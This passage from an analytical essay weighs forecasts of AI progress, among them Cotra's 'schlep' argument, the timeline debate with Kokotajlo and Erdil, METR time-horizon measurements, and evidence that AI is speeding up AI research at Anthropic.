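The disagreement is partly about what to compare, because leading models won't differ much from one another, and neither will competent scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did after allowing for cost, but their comparisons were mostly between one general scaffold and others designed for a particular benchmark. Having a reasonable scaffold at all seems to add much more than replacing one good scaffold with another.

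Scaffolds affect cost more than success rates. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, with nearly the same success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found differences of up to 40 times in tokens per solved task, while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 points. Gundlach and colleagues found cases where a different scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Cheaper answers make more jobs worth giving to an AI, so scaffolds matter for Cotra's economic claim even when they hardly change the scores.

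Across generations, the model clearly matters more than the scaffold, the software around it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists published SWE-bench scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%. GPT-4o's highest score is just over half the lowest score for the Claude models.

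It may become harder to separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt each to the other. Testing such a model in another scaffold also takes it out of the conditions it was trained for. They think scaffolds will stay important, though they say future models might build the tools they need.

### Unhobbling and reasoning models

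In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls much of Cotra's list "unhobbling", by which he means removing obvious handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. His examples are human feedback, chain-of-thought prompting, scaffolds, tools, further fine-tuning and longer context, which lets a model take in more text at once. He thinks the gains were roughly as large as those from more compute or from better algorithms, but admits they are harder to quantify than either. He uses "schlep" only for the work of fitting AI into a business, such as changing workflows and building infrastructure, whereas Cotra puts both under one heading. The distinction is useful because a laboratory can unhobble a model once for everyone, while each company has to do much of the integration work itself.

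He was most interested in GPT-4's inability to think coherently for more than a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan, check itself and correct errors over millions of tokens. To guess how much this would help, he used a result from the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play helped as much as 10 times more training. If language models behaved similarly, thinking 10,000 times longer would help as much as roughly 1,000 times more training compute.

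OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, a few months later. Training starts with an ordinary language model and problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes a long chain of thought and an answer, and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Over many problems, the model gets better at trying different approaches and catching its own errors.

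On one reading, this supports Cotra's post. She described chain-of-thought prompting as one example of a wider pattern, in which models do better when they can put more work into an answer, and she mentioned experiments with a symbol that lets a model pause before producing the next word. Reasoning models also work much like the model she imagined with a separate channel for its thoughts.

The other reading is that Cotra foresaw the benefit but not the method. Her examples give the model more room to think, whereas o1's developers trained the model to use that room, and nobody could get the same result in 2023 by writing a better prompt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) notes that the idea looks simple in retrospect, but that researchers had to do a lot of engineering and debugging and discard many alternatives to make it work. He says o1 came two years after GPT-4, though the gap was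 about a year and a half. He takes this as a warning that other simple-sounding advances will also be slow.

The first reading seems better as a judgement of the post, because Cotra predicted a direction and didn't claim to know the specific methods. But if reasoning models count as schlep, then her confidence that schlep would keep producing gains is partly confidence in long research projects with uncertain results.

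### If progress had stopped at GPT-4

Cotra's boldest claim about schlep is her forecast of major economic change within a decade even if models stayed at GPT-4's level. Nobody can test this directly, because developers went on to build better models. The closest evidence comes from models of similar size. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-bench tasks on its own, and the agent software of Devin, an early AI programmer, raised that to between 14% and 23%. GPT-4o reached 38.8% in its best scaffold. GPT-5 roughly doubled that score on a version of the test, with only modestly more training compute than GPT-4. Models could therefore improve a great deal without much more scale, but some of the improvement came from more efficient training, which Cotra's thought experiment rules out.

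Programming scores have not yet translated into much economic change. One explanation for slow adoption is that businesses haven't finished the schlep of fitting models into their work. Aschenbrenner expected them to still be doing this for one generation of models when a much better one arrived. If models stopped improving, businesses would have time to catch up. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that even if progress stalled, data on white-collar tasks would be easy enough to collect that AI should automate those tasks within five years.

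Patel disagrees and thinks less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would be lost. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. These are short tasks that involve only text, and he was a willing user, but he rated the results five out of ten. He blames the models' inability to learn on the job. A human editor improves over months by noticing small things, whereas a model loses what it has learned about his preferences when a session ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. More of the usual schlep would give the model better notes, but it still wouldn't learn on the job.

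Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the difference is one of degree. People learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, and a model could do the same through reinforcement learning. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He thought that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. If so, Patel's example reflects unfinished schlep. Greenblatt still shared Patel's doubt that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

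Patel returned to the subject in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying an industry of suppliers to create practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level general AI is not close. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that he expected labs to release early forms of continual learning in 2026 but thought matching people might take another five to ten years.

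Patel's argument is stronger against AI that can replace any employee than against Cotra's claim. Practice environments are expensive, but a skill learned once is available in every copy of the model, so paying to teach Excel can make sense even if the model never learns on its own. This works less well for knowledge specific to one firm or boss. Losing even a tenth of white-collar jobs, well within Patel's limit, would still be what most people consider a major economic change. But his estimate was for the models of 2025, which were much better than GPT-4. If scaling had stopped in 2023, Cotra's forecast looks possible but less likely than she thought, unless schlep includes the training that produced reasoning models.

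## From better systems to transformative AI, and how soon

In the November 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI) each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs done fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. The question excludes physical work and is about ability, so the date could come before employers had adopted the AI.

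### Why the medians were 4, 13 and 40 years

Kokotajlo and Cotra expected much the same route to transformative AI, language models plus a lot of tinkering, but Cotra thought the tinkering would take longer. Models were poor at learning an unfamiliar skill from a few examples, and they behaved erratically when an input was strange or deliberately misleading. She compared this to self-driving cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough years earlier except in rare cases, which then took years of work. Useful products had also come later than she expected, with those of 2023 about what she had pictured for 2021.

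Kokotajlo conceded the point about products. He had assumed that at least one laboratory would pursue the fastest route wholeheartedly, and none had. He now thought schlep and the laboratories' lack of conviction, more than compute, might hold progress back for the next five years. But he added only a few years to his forecast for this, reasoning that a laboratory can use a rough tool internally long before it is fit for consumers, and that an AI that could do a remote engineer's job could also do much of the remaining schlep. He guessed that OpenAI's research could go about ten times faster with such an AI. Cotra replied that "10x is a lot", and that a speedup of that size would come only after people had reorganised their work around the first systems of this kind.

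They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Kokotajlo thought Cotra and Erdil treated delays as a multiplier on the whole forecast. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. His example was that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for bad luck. He could picture the necessary steps finishing in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027.

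The largest difference may have come from disagreement over whether transformative AI would arrive "pre-overhang or post-overhang", as the moderator, Oliver Habryka, put it. The overhang was the room that companies still had to train much larger models just by spending more on readily available chips. Cotra expected it to last three or four years, until a training run cost tens of billions of dollars. After that, growth would depend on building data centres, chip factories and the machines that equip them, which is much slower. If the compute required is slightly less than the overhang can supply, transformative AI arrives by about 2027, but if it is slightly more, the wait could be many years longer. Kokotajlo thought the overhang would probably be enough, while Cotra gave that about a 25% chance, and this twofold difference in probability led to a threefold difference in their median forecasts.

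Erdil thought there was about a 50% chance that compute-based models like Tom Davidson's captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure they did, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. If they didn't, he saw no clear route to transformative AI, which is why he gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years. In his median world, training runs reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within a decade and AI becomes a valuable industry, but the models keep some bizarre weaknesses. They lose track of long arguments, can't debug complex code and are bad at judging which research to pursue. His example from 2023 was GPT-4, which could write programs but played tic-tac-toe badly.

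This came from a doubt about transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something very different. People, for example, run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah. Cotra also doubted that models would gain this ability within a few years. But she thought they could speed up AI research without it, because developers could train them directly on machine learning engineering.

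### Would the workarounds be enough?

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argued in *Process vs. Product* that language models lacked memory and the ability to explore. He responded to the dialogue with a test case, a software project that would take a skilled person a week. Workarounds already existed, such as retrieving stored notes, chain-of-thought prompting and loops like Auto-GPT, but he thought them too rigid for messy work. Developers had vast amounts of finished text to train on but very few records of how someone thinks through a week of work. He therefore expected the problem to require new techniques, and doubted anyone could find and perfect them in four years.

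Newman also asked how anyone could distinguish schlep from a missing ability. He argued that if GPT-4 needed only schlep to do valuable work, someone should already have been able to show it completing one substantial engineering project under friendly conditions. Kokotajlo agreed that no amount of schlep would let GPT-4 replace 99% of remote workers, and claimed only that it could produce perhaps ten times as much economic value as it did. He was counting on further training for the remaining progress. He said models lost track during long chains of thought because nobody had trained them to do otherwise. He would admit he was wrong if four years passed without progress on memory and exploratory work.

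Reasoning models received that training within a year, and by early 2026 AI agents had written a C compiler, a task that would take a person weeks or months. Newman was right that prompts and loops alone wouldn't be enough, and Kokotajlo was right that developers would quickly find something better. Memory is less settled. Patel complains that models can't learn on the job.

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman later described a fast scenario and a slow one. Even in the fast one, he could hardly imagine AI replacing people in 95% of economic activity before the end of 2028 without unusual luck. In the slow one, AI handles well-defined tasks but not the messy work around them. If AI does 80% of a job instantly and a person still does the other 20%, the job goes at most five times faster (1 ÷ 0.2). AI also only doubles the speed of researchers looking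 for breakthroughs in this scenario, and finds none itself. Newman thought the most important indicator was probably how much AI accelerates AI research, though he doubted outsiders would be able to see it.

### Capable AI and a changed world

In a 2025 conversation with Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. An agent that books travel has to fail in real use before it can learn from its failures. Its developers have to wait for that data and find customers willing to put up with the mistakes. A tool that writes research reports can be useful despite a few mistakes, but an agent that buys the wrong flight has spent someone's money. Narayanan had seen no sign that more compute alone would make agents reliable enough. He expected AI to transform the economy, but gradually, over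 decades.

Cotra replied that AI companies might get around this limit. They could train models on code, games, simulations and their own internal work, where data is easy to get, and rely on the resulting skills transferring to other domains. They could also use AI almost entirely to build better AI, in which case outsiders would see little until late. She said the two of them were asking different questions. She was asking where the first explosive consequences might appear, not when AI would replace every last worker, which can't happen until even the most cautious hospital or law firm adopts it.

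They did agree on a test. Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if outsiders could look inside AI companies and saw AI systems doing the work of team leads, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

By February 2026, Cotra thought most of the disagreement was over how long very capable AI would take to change the world. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), she observed that even people who were relaxed about the risks now often expected such AI within ten years. To compare views, she proposed supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, then asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. In the fastest view, centuries'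 worth of technology arrives within months. In what people call the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or think AI will merely prevent a slowdown.

The stronger thesis also depends on the premise that very capable AI would transform the world, and software benchmarks provide little evidence about that. Erdil, Newman and Narayanan all disputed the broader views of Cotra or Kokotajlo rather than the October post.

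### Cotra's forecasts since 2023

Cotra's own forecasts of software progress have mostly been too slow. Around the time of the dialogue, she began funding tests made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI agents to master them in two to three years. About a year later, she commented on *AI Timelines* that they looked likely to do it in one to one and a half. She said her timelines had become much shorter and were close to those of Ryan Greenblatt, who put his at about the geometric mean of her 2023 timeline (13 years) and Kokotajlo's (4 years), which is about 7 years.

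Cotra had been too optimistic about consumer products. She had expected to be using an agent to book flights, reserve restaurants and buy simple goods before agents could do programming tasks of an hour or more, but the programming came first. If both had arrived, she said, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. Narayanan's argument about the consequences of errors explains this order well, since a programmer can test code before relying on it.

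Her later forecasts use METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which AI agents succeed about half the time. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 12 hours, or that it can do everything an employee does in that time. METR first found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. After a 2026 update to the tasks, *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

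On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast for that date was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 5 hours to 100 in about 13 months takes 4.3 doublings, or one every three months.

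The measurement behind the revision was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and had often estimated how long they would take people. Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of 19 tasks estimated to take people over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She also doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year, so her new forecast may be impossible to check.

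Time horizons may also mean less for tasks this long, because a month-long project can usefully be split among workers in a way that fixing one small bug can't. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a manager agent could divide a much larger project among worker agents, which would keep records detailed enough that none of them needed to understand the whole. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task, and people on a team benefit from knowing the bigger picture in ways that a list of tickets doesn't capture. But agents are cheap and can produce far more documentation than human teams would tolerate, so she thought it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. Agent teams are a clear example of the post's "systems", because the extra ability comes from organising models rather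 than enlarging them.

Most other forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Forecasters with the best records on world events did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. By then, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, more than twice what Erdil had imagined a single laboratory earning a decade after the dialogue. Erdil had already cut his median estimate of the wait from 40 years to 30. But Todd found no large effect on GDP or employment. He and most forecasters had expected this, and Narayanan's view would also predict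 it.

### Anthropic's research speeds up

METR gave outsiders a partial look at Newman's main indicator on 5 November 2026, when it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. The measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration,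 though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Her estimate has three steps.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, and only the methods have sped up. If methods supplied a share *s* of past progress, they must now improve *m* times as fast, where *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) = 2, so *m* = 1 + 1/*s*. A share of a half gives 3, and two thirds gives 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
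2. Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. She assumes the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). If the compute for experiments hasn't sped up, labour must rise by the square of the gain, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much in all.

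Cotra compares multiplying research labour by ten to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate. The estimate also helps to settle her 2023 argument with Kokotajlo. Even if AI now multiplies research labour by ten, methods are improving only two or three times as fast.

Each step amplifies any error in the starting figure. Lorica notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. If the starting figure is 1.4 and methods supplied half of past progress, the first two steps give a labour gain of only about 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's explanations for the lower figure. Benchmarks may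 have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Cotra found it striking that Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain, but such reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging their own speed-up. Anthropic itself warns in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in code written per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times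 in 2026.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. The redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. That interpretation is hard to defend given the internal models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, the kind Newman expected AI to do well.

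### Compute as the next bottleneck

Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, reaches superintelligence within a year. The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI can't supply much more of it quickly. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson is confident that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is much less sure that progress will then keep accelerating.

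The doubling is evidence against the strictest version of the objection, that extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows too. It doesn't rule out a later bottleneck, which Davidson thinks was always more plausible. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, as the Transformer's advantage over older designs suggests, and researchers couldn't discover or benefit from those methods without more training compute. METR foresaw no bottleneck within the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Even without any further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

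His argument against the strict version assumes METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up. If better training methods caused it instead, compute could still tightly limit what extra labour achieves. Davidson points out that this would also be a reason to expect faster progress, because each unit of research effort would be producing more than he had thought.

### If AI finds the ideas

AI's ability to do engineering supports the October post's argument, because it makes schlep cheaper and faster. It also supports Kokotajlo's guess that AI would take over much of the schlep once it could work as an engineer. Researchers are already gaining more than the factor of two in Newman's slow scenario, according to Cotra's estimate and even the lower one that starts from 1.4.

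The stronger thesis needs more than this, because faster engineering may not produce any missing ideas. The best evidence that AI can have new ideas comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new insights. However, a mathematician starts with a stated problem and can check a proof, whereas someone looking for a better way to train AI often has to decide which problem is worth solving, and may need an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works.

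If AI can do this as well, and a breakthrough turns out to be necessary, forecasts of the date would change little, but the claim that existing methods are enough would be false. If automated researchers found a way for models to learn on the job, people could disagree about whether that advance was schlep or a breakthrough, as they can about reasoning models.
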